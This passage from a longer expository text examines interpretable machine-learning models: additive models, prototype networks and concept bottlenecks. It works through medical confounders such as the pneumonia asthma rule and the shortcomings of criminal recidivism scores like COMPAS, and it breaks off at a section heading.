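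Rudin explains this with the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within some margin of the best. Limited data often fits many different models about equally well, so the set can be large, and a large and varied set probably contains a simple model. She offers this as a theory, not a guarantee. D'Amour and colleagues call this abundance of similarly accurate models underspecification. Rudin sees it as an opportunity, because experts can pick a model they understand. But equal test accuracy doesn't show which models rely on a confounder, and the simple ones may rely on it as much as the others. At the invented clinic, the rule "ill if the scan has a marker" is easy to understand but relies entirely on the confounder.

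Interpretable models also take more work to build. Doctors often use scoring systems, which add up whole-number points for a few facts about a patient. With $x_{i,j}$ as fact $j$ about patient $i$, $y_i$ as 1 or −1 for the outcome, and $b_j$ as the points, Rudin's method looks for

$$\min_{b_j\in\{-10,\dots,10\}}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\Big(1+e^{-y_i\sum_j b_jx_{i,j}}\Big)+\lambda\,\#\{j:b_j\neq0\}$$

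The first part measures how badly the score fits the data, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each fact the score uses. Allowing only whole numbers makes the search much harder. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical score by hand before an algorithm helped him. She thinks this effort is worthwhile when the stakes are high, because the harm from a flawed model outweighs the analyst's time.

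Rudin's conclusion is more modest than the title of her paper. She suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable one exists, or a weaker rule that organisations introducing an opaque model must report how well interpretable methods do. Neither rule would ensure that a model stays accurate when the data change, and Rudin and Carlson list robustness among the properties that developers have to build in. Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, recommend several measures, including transparent models, representative data and extensive testing under changed conditions.

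### Models made of curves

Generalized additive models have given Rudin's argument its best-known medical example. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted probability $p$, such a model has the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

The left side is the log-odds of the outcome, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline. Each $f_j$ is a curve for one variable. The $f_{ij}$ are optional terms for pairs of variables, which a reader can view as heat maps. Logistic regression is the special case with no pair terms, where every curve is a straight line. Each term averages zero over the training data, so a positive value raises a patient's risk above the baseline and a negative value lowers it. Adding 1 to any term multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the other terms are. People can therefore read one curve at a time and change it without altering the others.

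Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, fitted additive models to two sets of hospital records. One covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom about 11% died. The other covered nearly 300,000 patients and was used to predict who would be readmitted within 30 days. The table gives the AUC on test patients.

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
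| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, no pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

These results support Rudin's claim about accuracy, as do more recent ones. In 2026, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a new additive model on 300 tabular datasets. It ranked in the top third of about 30 methods and performed comparably to leading boosted trees.

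The model by Dimitriadis and colleagues may be much harder to read than Caruana's pneumonia model, however. Caruana's had 56 terms, one for each of the 46 variables and ten for pairs of variables. Dimitriadis and colleagues include every pair, because versions without pairs did less well in their tests. With 46 variables, that would make 1,081 terms. Training penalises large terms, so many may end up small, but someone still has to decide which ones to look at.

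The readmission model built by Caruana and colleagues had 4,456 terms, which would take 74 hours to read at a minute each. Instead, they showed the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients, and they suggest sorting the rest by importance. Fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, so a doctor could check an individual prediction this way. But a shortcut that affects only a few patients would be far down a list sorted by overall importance, so a reader might never reach it.

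### The asthma rule

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

Another method in the project produced if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that even people without a medical background could question this. The project's doctors told the team that the pattern was probably real. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, so they usually admitted asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. These patients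 probably also noticed breathing problems sooner and came to hospital earlier. As a result, they died less often than other patients.

The rule was therefore accurate for patients who received this care, but the project's goal was to use the model's predictions to decide who should receive it. If hospitals had sent asthmatic patients home because of their low predicted risk, more of these patients would have died. That would have been a concept shift caused by the model. Caruana points out that an insurer could safely use the same pattern to estimate next year's costs, as long as the care stays the same.

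The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the pattern too. They knew ways to fix it, such as retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, but they decided not to use the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing a single weight.

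In this case, the readable model was useful even though nobody planned to deploy it, because it exposed a problem in the data that affected every model trained on them. Developers who prefer an opaque model could also fit a readable one to the same records and look for unexpected patterns. This check would miss any patterns that only the opaque model had learned, and the team did not trust the network because it might have learned some.

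The case also suggests that people can miss an error in a model they can read. In the 2015 additive model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause was again earlier and more aggressive care, and say the original team had not recognised these patterns. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) report that such effects appear in pneumonia records from 1989 whatever kind of model they fit. The logistic regression that the original team considered safe therefore probably had negative weights for lung disease and chest pain, and nobody seems to have noticed them.

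The curves also reflected how staff had recorded the data. Most patients had a value of zero for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, because nobody had measured it or staff had assumed it was normal. The model gave these patients a lower risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look well. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. When Caruana and colleagues checked, they found no patients in that range, because the records listed every normal heart rate as zero. A deep network could have learned the same patterns without anyone having a reason to check the records.

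### Editing one term

Suppose that a patient's risk of death is 20% before an additive model takes asthma into account, and that the asthma term is −0.5. A risk of 20% means odds of 1:4, or log-odds of −1.39. Adding the asthma term gives −1.89, and

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1.89}}\approx 0.13$$

so the model predicts 13%. Setting the term to zero brings the prediction back to 20%.

That figure is roughly the risk of a similar patient without asthma who received the usual care, not the asthma patient's own risk without intensive care. The earlier example of an invented chronic condition shows how large the difference can be. Patients with the condition had a 20% risk of death under ordinary care, compared with 10% for everyone else, but intensive treatment lowered their risk to 5%. A model fitted to those records would learn a term of −0.75 for the condition. Deleting that term would raise their predicted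 risk from 5% to 10%, still only half their risk under ordinary care. The correct term would be +0.81, but nobody could calculate it from the records because the hospital had treated all of these patients intensively.

Caruana and colleagues mention redrawing the asthma term so that it raises the predicted risk, but doctors or another study would have to supply the size of the increase. Deleting the term is more cautious, but it still leaves the predicted risk for asthmatic patients too low if asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

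Removing asthma from the data and retraining is worse, because other variables can act as proxies for it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and that 5% of those with asthma die, compared with 10% of the rest. Wheezing affects 80% of the asthmatic patients and 10% of the others, and has no effect of its own on the risk of death. A model that includes both variables gives wheezing a term of zero. But 16 of the 240 wheezing patients die (6.7%), compared with 74 of the other 760 (9.7%), so a model without the asthma variable learns that wheezing is protective. It still underestimates the risk for most asthmatic patients, and now also for the 80 wheezing patients without asthma.

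Caruana therefore recommends keeping such variables in the data and editing their terms after training. But editing one term can leave part of the problem in the others. In the 1989 records, Lengerich and colleagues found that a history of chest pain lowered the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. An additive model multiplies these effects on the odds. A patient with all three conditions, whose risk would otherwise be 20%, would get a predicted risk of about 10%. Deleting only the asthma term would raise it to about 13%.

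### A tool for doctors

Doctors usually need a programmer to change a model's curve. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool that lets them do it on screen. A user can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, delete its effect or force it to rise steadily.

To force a rise, the tool looks for the closest curve that never falls. If the original has the value $f_b$ in range $b$, which contains $n_b$ patients, the new values $f'_b$ minimise

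$$\sum_b n_b\,(f'_b-f_b)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f'_1\le f'_2\le\cdots$$

Suppose three neighbouring ranges have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and contain 10, 30 and 10 patients. The last two scores are in the wrong order, so the tool replaces both with their weighted average, 0.45, and leaves the first unchanged.

A physician on Wang's team used the tool on a model that predicted which children would need treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped for temperatures between 103 and 104°F, although a high fever is a sign of sepsis. The physician suspected that doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before treating these children for sepsis. The model had learned from records of who received treatment, so a delay could look like a lower risk. The team flattened the dip. They also raised the predicted risk for children with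 very low blood pressure. Some of those readings were probably measurement errors, but the team preferred a false alarm to a missed case.

The team then edited the model of pneumonia deaths. They deleted the effect of asthma and raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, whom the model had scored like people 30 years younger. In a sample of 5,000 patients, the second change affected 28 people and added two false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004.

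These figures don't show whether the edit was good. The tool measures accuracy on patients from the same hospitals, whose outcomes reflect the treatment they received. An asthma term that correctly predicted the risk without intensive care would fit these patients worse than the original term. A developer who rejected every edit that lowered accuracy would therefore keep the asthma error. To find out whether an edit helps, researchers would need data on patients who received different care, or a careful trial.

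Edits also depend on who makes them. Wang and colleagues had seven data scientists try the tool on a model that predicted loan repayment. The model gave lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Two participants raised these scores, one of them because he didn't want to punish people for having no debt. Another kept the pattern because people who have never borrowed may be less reliable borrowers, and a fourth wanted to ask a finance expert first. All seven gave the tool the highest rating for enjoyment, but one worried that people could use it to add any relationship they liked. To discourage this, the tool records every edit and shows which groups of patients it affects.

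### Treatment effects in risk curves

The researchers in these cases found suspicious patterns by looking at curves and asking doctors about them. Lengerich and colleagues automated part of this search by using doctors' tendency to start a treatment when a test result passes a round number.

Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises steadily with some blood measure, from 10% at a value of 4 to 20% at a value of 6. A treatment halves the risk, and doctors give it to everyone above 5. In the hospital's records, the risk climbs to almost 15% just below 5 and drops to 7.5% just above it. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the curve has a hump instead of a sudden drop. Lengerich and colleagues fit an additive model and test each of its curves for both patterns. To detect a sudden change, they compare how well the curve fits the data before and after they replace the change with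 a straight line. To detect a hump, they look for points where the curve changes direction.

Researchers applied an interpretable modeling method to intensive-care records from a single hospital system over three decades. Moderately high sodium in the blood raised the risk of death, as expected. But patients with levels above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, and doctors gave more fluids and electrolytes at the highest levels. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, had a similar pattern. In the most recent records, the risk was highest at moderately raised levels and fell sharply at severe ones, where doctors were more likely to use dialysis.

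An admission model trained on these records would repeat the asthma mistake by giving some of the sickest patients a low priority. The curves also changed over time. High blood urea nitrogen was a strong warning sign in the oldest records but had a much smaller effect in the newest, probably because treatment had improved. A model trained on the old records would therefore be out of date even if the patients were the same, and comparing its curves with newer ones would show where.

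The tests produce candidates for doctors to examine, because some curves should change direction. The curve for sodium should, for example, since both very low and very high levels are dangerous. A yes-or-no variable such as asthma has only two values, so it has no curve whose shape could look suspicious, and someone has to know which direction its effect should go to recognize that it is wrong.

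### Prototype networks

A curve for each variable makes sense for age or sodium but not for the brightness of a single pixel. For images, Rudin and her collaborators use networks that compare parts of a new image with prototypes, which are small parts of training images typical of a class. A network that recognises birds might compare one part of a photograph with the head of a particular sparrow and another part with its feathers.

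The early layers of the network turn each patch $u$ of the image into a list of numbers $z_u$. The network compares these with the list $p_j$ for each prototype and keeps the best match. The score for class $k$ is a weighted sum:

$$s_k=\sum_j w_{kj}\,\max_u\,\mathrm{sim}(z_u,p_j)$$

The prototypes and weights are part of the calculation, so they are not a post hoc explanation. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from, though harder to train. If a chest X-ray network used a metal token as a prototype for pneumonia, a radiologist would probably recognise the problem at once.

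Researchers have used this structure to correct networks. Barnett and colleagues' IAIA-BL (2021) classifies masses in mammograms. Radiologists marked the relevant area on a small number of training images, and training penalised prototypes that responded to anything outside it. In 2023, Nauta and colleagues applied a similar network, PIP-Net, to X-rays of fractures and photographs of skin lesions. Its prototypes revealed unwanted text in the X-rays, and the researchers showed that a person can correct the network by switching off an unwanted prototype, much as a doctor can delete a term in an additive model.

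Like deleting a variable, switching off a prototype can fail if developers then retrain the network, because the network can learn a new prototype for the same cue. Bontempelli and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with ProtoPDebug. A person marks which prototypes to remove and which to keep, and further training penalises any prototype that resembles one marked for removal.

PIP-Net and ProtoPDebug rely on people to recognise a bad prototype from a picture of it. But the network compares lists of numbers, and two patches can have similar numbers for reasons that nobody can see. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does It?* (2021) that ordinary image compression, or changes too small for people to notice, could greatly alter which patches the network scored as similar.

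The problem is serious for X-rays because, as Zech and colleagues found, most regions of a chest scan are enough to identify the hospital it came from. A prototype could therefore show a convincing shadow in the lung, which a radiologist would approve, and still match new scans mainly because they came from the same scanner. To detect this, developers would have to alter the scan's sharpness or contrast and check whether the match changed, the same kind of test they would run on an opaque network.

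### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model makes its prediction in two stages. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines it as

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The first stage, $g$, estimates concepts that people chose and labelled in the training data, such as "shadow on the lung" or "enlarged heart". The second stage, $f$, predicts the diagnosis from those estimates alone. A doctor who disagrees with an estimate can correct it and see how the diagnosis changes. In principle, a marker on the scan can't affect the diagnosis unless it is one of the concepts.

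In practice, information about the marker can get through anyway, a problem known as concept leakage. At the invented clinic, half the patients are ill, and ill and healthy patients differ in how often their scans show a shadow (80% and 20%) and a marker (90% and 10%). Suppose a model there has only one concept, the shadow, and its first stage gives these estimates:

| What the scan shows | Estimated probability of a shadow |
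|---|---|
| Shadow and marker | 0.9 |
| Shadow only | 0.8 |
| Marker only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

Each of these numbers encodes whether there is a marker as well as whether there is a shadow. Rounding them hides the marker and makes the model appear to recognise shadows perfectly. A flexible second stage can learn to predict "ill" for 0.9 and 0.2 and "healthy" for 0.8 and 0.1, so that the diagnosis depends entirely on the marker. If developers train both stages together, training will favour this arrangement because it makes the diagnoses more accurate.

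*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy possible from the true concepts alone. For example, if knowing only whether a scan shows a shadow allows at most 80% accuracy, and a model reaches 90%, the leakage is 10 percentage points. If that model relies on markers that staff put on the scans, its accuracy falls to 50% when staff start placing them at random, while a model that used the shadow would stay at 80%.

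Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose a doctor records whether there is a shadow by entering exactly 1 or 0, and the second stage treats these like the nearest values from its training, 0.9 and 0.1. It then predicts "ill" whenever there is a shadow, and its accuracy on the clinic's usual patients falls from 90% to 80%, even though everything the doctor entered was correct. A hospital might conclude that doctors should not correct the concepts.

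Another measure uses mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes task leakage as the case where

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

meaning that the estimate of a concept reveals more about the diagnosis than the concept itself does. At the clinic, the true shadow provides 0.28 bits of information about the diagnosis and the leaking estimate provides 0.64. Estimates can also leak information about one another. With real images, researchers can only approximate these quantities. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested one such approximation mainly on artificial data, where they could control the amount of leakage. It followed the expected trends, but how stable it was depended on the type of classifier they used to compute it.

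*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares leakage in four kinds of concept model, with one training run for each. Zero leakage means that a model's concept estimates carry no information beyond the concepts.

| Model | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (CEM) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic (ProbCBM) | 0.108 | 0.041 |
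| Energy-based (ECBM) | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The low score that makes the energy-based model look best is misleading because the model predicts the label from the image, not from its concepts. Its predictions therefore don't depend on extra information being encoded in the concepts, and someone reading the concepts could still be wrong about how the model reached its prediction. The embedding model represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one, which raises accuracy but leaves more room for other information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that such models may be less interpretable than the standard kind for this reason.

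Developers can check for leakage using concepts that should be irrelevant. An old rib fracture, for example, might reveal nothing about whether a patient has pneumonia. If the model's estimates of "old rib fracture" still help predict pneumonia, they must contain other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) extends this test to the whole list of concepts. It trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the estimates, starting with the concepts least related to the label, and checks whether the estimates give better predictions.

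The most direct remedy is to round each estimate to 0 or 1 before the second stage. At the clinic, this would remove the marker and lower the accuracy to 80%. Developers may be reluctant to accept that loss, especially since the leaking model would score higher on an ordinary test. They could add more concepts to recover some of the accuracy, but doctors would have to label each one in the training images.

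Rounding does not help if the first stage, usually an opaque neural network, estimates the concept by a shortcut. If radiologists at one hospital record shadows more often than those at another, the network can learn to predict a shadow whenever a scan comes from the first hospital's scanner. The second stage would then use the plausibly named concept in a sensible way, so a doctor reading the model would find nothing wrong. The error would show up only if someone compared the estimated shadows with the scans, preferably at a hospital with different recording habits.

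## Risk scores in criminal justice

American courts widely use risk scores in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole, as Stevenson and Cox report in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026). But a judge can't check a crime prediction the way a doctor can check a model's estimate of a shadow against the scan, because no complete record exists of who commits crimes. Some risk scores are secret and others fit on one page, so they are a useful test of Rudin's case for interpretable models.

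### What the scores predict

A recidivism score usually estimates the chance that police will arrest or charge someone again within a fixed period, often two years. Some developers count only charges that lead to a conviction. Either way, a crime that police never connect to the person does not appear in the data.

Suppose that 1,000 people leave jail in each of two districts, and that 300 in each district commit a crime within two years. Police arrest 60% of the offenders in the first district and 20% in the second, so the records show 180 and 60 new arrests. A model whose only input is the district will predict risks of 18% and 6%. Those predictions are accurate for arrests, with an AUC of 0.64, but their AUC for crime is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

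Removing the district from the data would not solve this, because policing also affects people's records. Someone from a heavily policed district will tend to have more prior arrests than someone from a lightly policed one who has done the same things. A readable model might add a point for two or more prior arrests, and a judge would probably find that sensible. But the judge could not tell from the model how much of that point reflects the person's conduct and how much reflects local policing.

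Whether a risk score's reliance on differences in policing is a Clever Hans error depends on the task. A sheriff planning jail space needs to predict arrests, so those differences are relevant. A judge deciding whom to release wants to know about crimes, and differences in policing confound that prediction. Testing the model in another county won't necessarily expose the problem, because the test labels there are arrests too. To detect it, researchers would need a measure of crime that doesn't depend on the police, such as a confidential survey.

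The problem also arises in practice. *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap* (Sampson, 2026, in Vital City) reports that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020. Drug crime may have fallen too. However, *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis in which changes in policing contributed about as much as changes in criminal behaviour to the differences in arrests between Chicagoans born in different years.

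Contact with the police may change other things that risk scores measure. *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?* (Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health) describes research in which adolescents' antisocial attitudes and behaviour increased after each arrest or conviction. Using convictions as the label excludes some arrests that should not have happened, but it still omits crimes for which police arrested nobody.

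### Guessing at a secret formula

Northpointe, now called Equivant, sells risk scores under the name COMPAS. Clerks or defendants fill in a 137-item questionnaire, and the software returns scores from 1 to 10. Rudin points out that, according to its documentation, COMPAS would be an interpretable model if Northpointe published it. It is opaque only because the formula is a trade secret, so outsiders have had to infer it from the scores.

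In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its journalists obtained COMPAS scores for 11,757 people in Broward County, Florida, and searched court records for new arrests within two years. They also fitted a regression to identify which facts about a defendant were associated with a medium or high score. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive one, after adjustment for age, sex, prior offences, type of charge and rearrest.

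A formula that ignores race could produce scores that appear to depend on it. ProPublica's regression sorted people into three age bands, including one from 25 to 45. A secret formula might rate everyone under 30 as high risk and everyone else as low. If 50% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants in that band are under 30, the formula will rate those same percentages as high risk. A regression that controls for age only by band will attribute the difference to race.

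*The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) similarly objects that ProPublica assumed the score changes linearly with age. The published regression used three age bands instead, but the objection still matters because Black defendants in the Broward data tended to be younger. An earlier reply by the criminologists Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, argues that ProPublica used faulty statistics and failed to show that COMPAS itself was biased.

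Rudin and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the formula. Northpointe's guide for practitioners gives the violence score, without the values of the weights, as

$$-w_1\,\text{age}-w_2\,\text{age at first arrest}+w_3\,\text{violence}+w_4\,\text{education and work}+w_5\,\text{noncompliance}$$

and describes the general score in similar terms. For people with no earlier arrests, age and age at first arrest are the same. If they also have the lowest possible values on everything else, their scores depend only on age and should form the lower edge of a plot of scores against age. Under the guide's formula, that edge would be a straight line. For the general score, it was bent. It fell by 0.056 a year up to about age 33, by 0.032 a year until 50, and by 0.021 a year after that.

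After subtracting the effect of age from the COMPAS score, Rudin and colleagues used several methods to predict the remainder. Adding race as an input to the most accurate method reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They suggest that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

That conclusion is also a guess about a hidden formula. The researchers had only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score, and none of those about education, work or drug use. They also found surprisingly little sign that COMPAS relied on criminal history. Northpointe replied that it counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the relationship became somewhat clearer, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.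 Northpointe also called the formula in its guide an informal description, and the researchers took this as a sign that they had been right about age.

Publishing the formula would have answered these questions quickly, but it would not have settled the dispute over ProPublica's other main finding, which was about COMPAS's errors. Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Northpointe answered that the ratings were equally predictive for both groups, and ProPublica stood by its findings.

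A score can have similar predictive value for two groups and still have uneven error rates. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Among all defendants, the rates were 51% and 39%. When rearrest rates differ this much, a score whose ratings carry the same risk in both groups will generally make uneven errors. Rudin and colleagues found a similar disparity with a model that used only age.

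But both sides treated arrests as an accurate record of who had reoffended. If police were quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the gap between 51% and 39% would partly reflect policing. Neither side could work out how much from its calculations, or from a copy of the formula.

### Mistakes on the form

Secrecy also makes it harder to correct an individual's score. Rudin gives the example of a form with 130 items, each with a 1% chance of a typing error. If the errors are independent, the share of forms with at least one is

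$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

Most of these errors would not affect any particular score, though. The same calculation gives 23% for the violence score, which uses at most 26 items, and 3% for a model with three items. The 1% error rate is an assumption, but mistakes in such records are common enough to matter. ProPublica checked a sample of 400 cases in which it had matched people's scores to their criminal records and found errors in 3.75% of them.

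Even a short, public scoring form can produce a badly wrong score. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple form of this kind, which made him look much less dangerous than he was. He went free before his trial and murdered a bystander.

A public formula lets people show that a mistake changed their score. Glenn Rodríguez noticed an error on his COMPAS form only after a parole board had refused to release him, and he couldn't prove that the error had changed his score. With a table of points, he could have corrected the entry and recalculated the total. Northpointe says that every agency using its scores has full access to the variables and the scoring process, but the people being scored do not have this access.

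### Three rules instead of a questionnaire

CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped to develop, looks for a short list of if-then rules. With $f$ as the list and $y_i$ as the outcome for person $i$, it minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[f(x_i)\neq y_i]+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Broward data, CORELS found the best possible list in under a minute. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

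Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of true and false positives in Broward. COMPAS was not very accurate, though. If medium and high ratings count as predictions of arrest, ProPublica's figures imply that COMPAS was correct for about 65% of 7,214 people, compared with about 55% for predicting no arrest for everybody.

The first rule is plainly objectionable because it predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man who comes before the court, even if he has no record. Rudin and colleagues say they don't recommend using the list, and that the advantage of a readable model is that people can criticise it. Rudin and Carlson present another small model for the same outcome, which uses juvenile crimes instead of sex and sets the main age limit at 26. Both models are easy to follow, but reading them won't show whether police arrest more young men because young men commit more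 crimes or because police watch them more closely.

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Dressel and Farid concluded that COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice, and that a linear formula with two inputs did as well as COMPAS. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues replied in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* (2018) that the study had made the task too easy for the human participants. Dressel and Farid had picked out the relevant risk factors and given participants feedback, while a real case file mixes relevant and irrelevant information. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues also read the results as showing that COMPAS was more accurate than individuals and only matched groups of 20.

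Later work supports part of that reply. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports that Skeem and colleagues found that algorithms outperformed people on three datasets, especially when there were many risk factors. But the criticism applies only to the comparison with people and doesn't explain why COMPAS needs a long questionnaire to match a formula with two inputs.

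### From Florida to Kentucky

Wang and colleagues also tested how scores perform in a new place. They used records for 1,954 people in Broward and about 250,000 in Kentucky to predict six types of crime over six months and two years. Within each place, the best interpretable models were about as accurate as the best opaque ones. For the two-year outcomes in Kentucky, their AUCs differed by less than 0.01.

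Both interpretable and less interpretable models performed worse when tested outside the region where they were trained, and interpretability gave no visible protection. When the researchers trained models in Kentucky to predict any new crime within two years and tested them in Broward, the AUC of the less interpretable models was 0.035 to 0.060 lower than that of models trained in Broward. The interpretable models showed a similar pattern. When models were trained in Broward and tested in Kentucky, the loss was 0.051 to 0.086 for the less interpretable models and 0.046 to 0.120 for the interpretable ones.

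The simplest models show how much the two places differ. Each gives a score of 0, 1, 2 or 3, corresponding to risks of 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%.

| Broward: one point for each | Kentucky: one point for each |
|---|---|
| Age 31 or under | At least 2 prior arrests |
| At least 4 prior misdemeanour charges | At least 3 prior arrests |
| A charge in the last three years | At least 5 prior arrests |

The Broward and Kentucky scores can rank the same two people in opposite orders. For a 25-year-old whose only prior arrest led to one charge last year, the Broward score gives a risk of 50% and the Kentucky score 12%. For a 45-year-old with five arrests, all for felonies more than three years ago, the Broward score gives 12% and the Kentucky score 73%.

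The difference in age matches the data, in which the risk of a new crime peaked between 18 and 29 in Broward but in the early to mid-30s in Kentucky. Overall rates over two years also differed, at 46% in Broward and 20% in Kentucky, but a difference in overall rates alone would be label shift, which doesn't lower the AUC.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from differences in how the two datasets label recidivism. In Broward, any new charge counted as recidivism, while in Kentucky only charges that led to a conviction did. A model could therefore lose accuracy when moved between the two datasets even if people in both places behaved the same way. Kentucky also changed its risk assessment policies while collecting the data. The experiment shows that these scores should not be moved between these two datasets without retraining, but it can't show how much of the loss comes from differences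 in crime.

A model that is stable across samples from one place may not work elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues trained the simple Kentucky scores on five overlapping parts of the data, at least four of the five versions were usually identical. That is good evidence that the rules don't depend on which Kentuckians are in the sample, but not that they would work in Florida.

Training on data from many places is another option. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Kentucky and many other jurisdictions use, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions, and its formula is public. Wang and colleagues compared the PSA with two models trained on Kentucky data. The table gives each model's AUC for predicting a new conviction within two years.

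| Model | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| PSA | 0.692 | 0.713 |
| Kentucky additive model | 0.742 | 0.751 |
| Kentucky three-point score | 0.705 | 0.708 |

Local training clearly helped the additive model, but the three-point score performed about as well as the PSA. The local models also had an advantage because the researchers trained and tested them on the same outcome. Courts use the PSA to assess risk before trial, a period that averages 109 days in Kentucky.

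### People born later

A risk score can also become outdated in the place where it was developed. Montana and colleagues used data on 1,057 people from Chicago whom researchers had followed since childhood. They trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to those born in the mid-1990s.

A line through the origin, fitted to actual outcomes against predicted risks, has a slope of 1 when the predictions are right on average. For a logistic regression with a few standard risk factors, such as sex, family poverty and self-control, the slope was 0.97 in the older group and 0.53 in the younger one. In the younger group, a predicted risk of 40% therefore corresponded to an actual risk of about 21%, and the model overpredicted arrest by 89% (1/0.53 ≈ 1.89). A regression with 35 possible inputs overpredicted by 56%, and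 random forests, which are much harder to interpret, gave similar results.

Lowering all the predictions would not have fixed the problem, because arrests had not only become rarer; the relationships between the predictors and arrest had also changed. Having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher risk in the younger group. This kind of change, called correlation shift, also affected the ranking. When Montana and colleagues trained one model on each group and used both to rank the younger people, the two models agreed on only 53% of the riskiest quarter, on average. Which coefficients changed depended on the variables in the model, so the reversal for immigrant families may not be a reliable finding by itself.

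The comparison was possible because people can read the coefficients of a logistic regression. But someone who read only the older model would have had no reason to suspect it was out of date. Its coefficients were all plausible, and the evidence against them came from people who were still children when the older group reached adulthood.

Courts don't use these models. The scores they do use usually predict only a few years ahead and rely heavily on criminal history, and most of the people in the Chicago study were not defendants. Montana and colleagues partly addressed these differences by adding arrests at 17 or 18 and predicting arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes in the younger group improved to 0.60 and 0.74, so the models still overpredicted. The error could also change direction, because the long fall in arrests has since levelled off or reversed for many offences.

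### Old records after a reform

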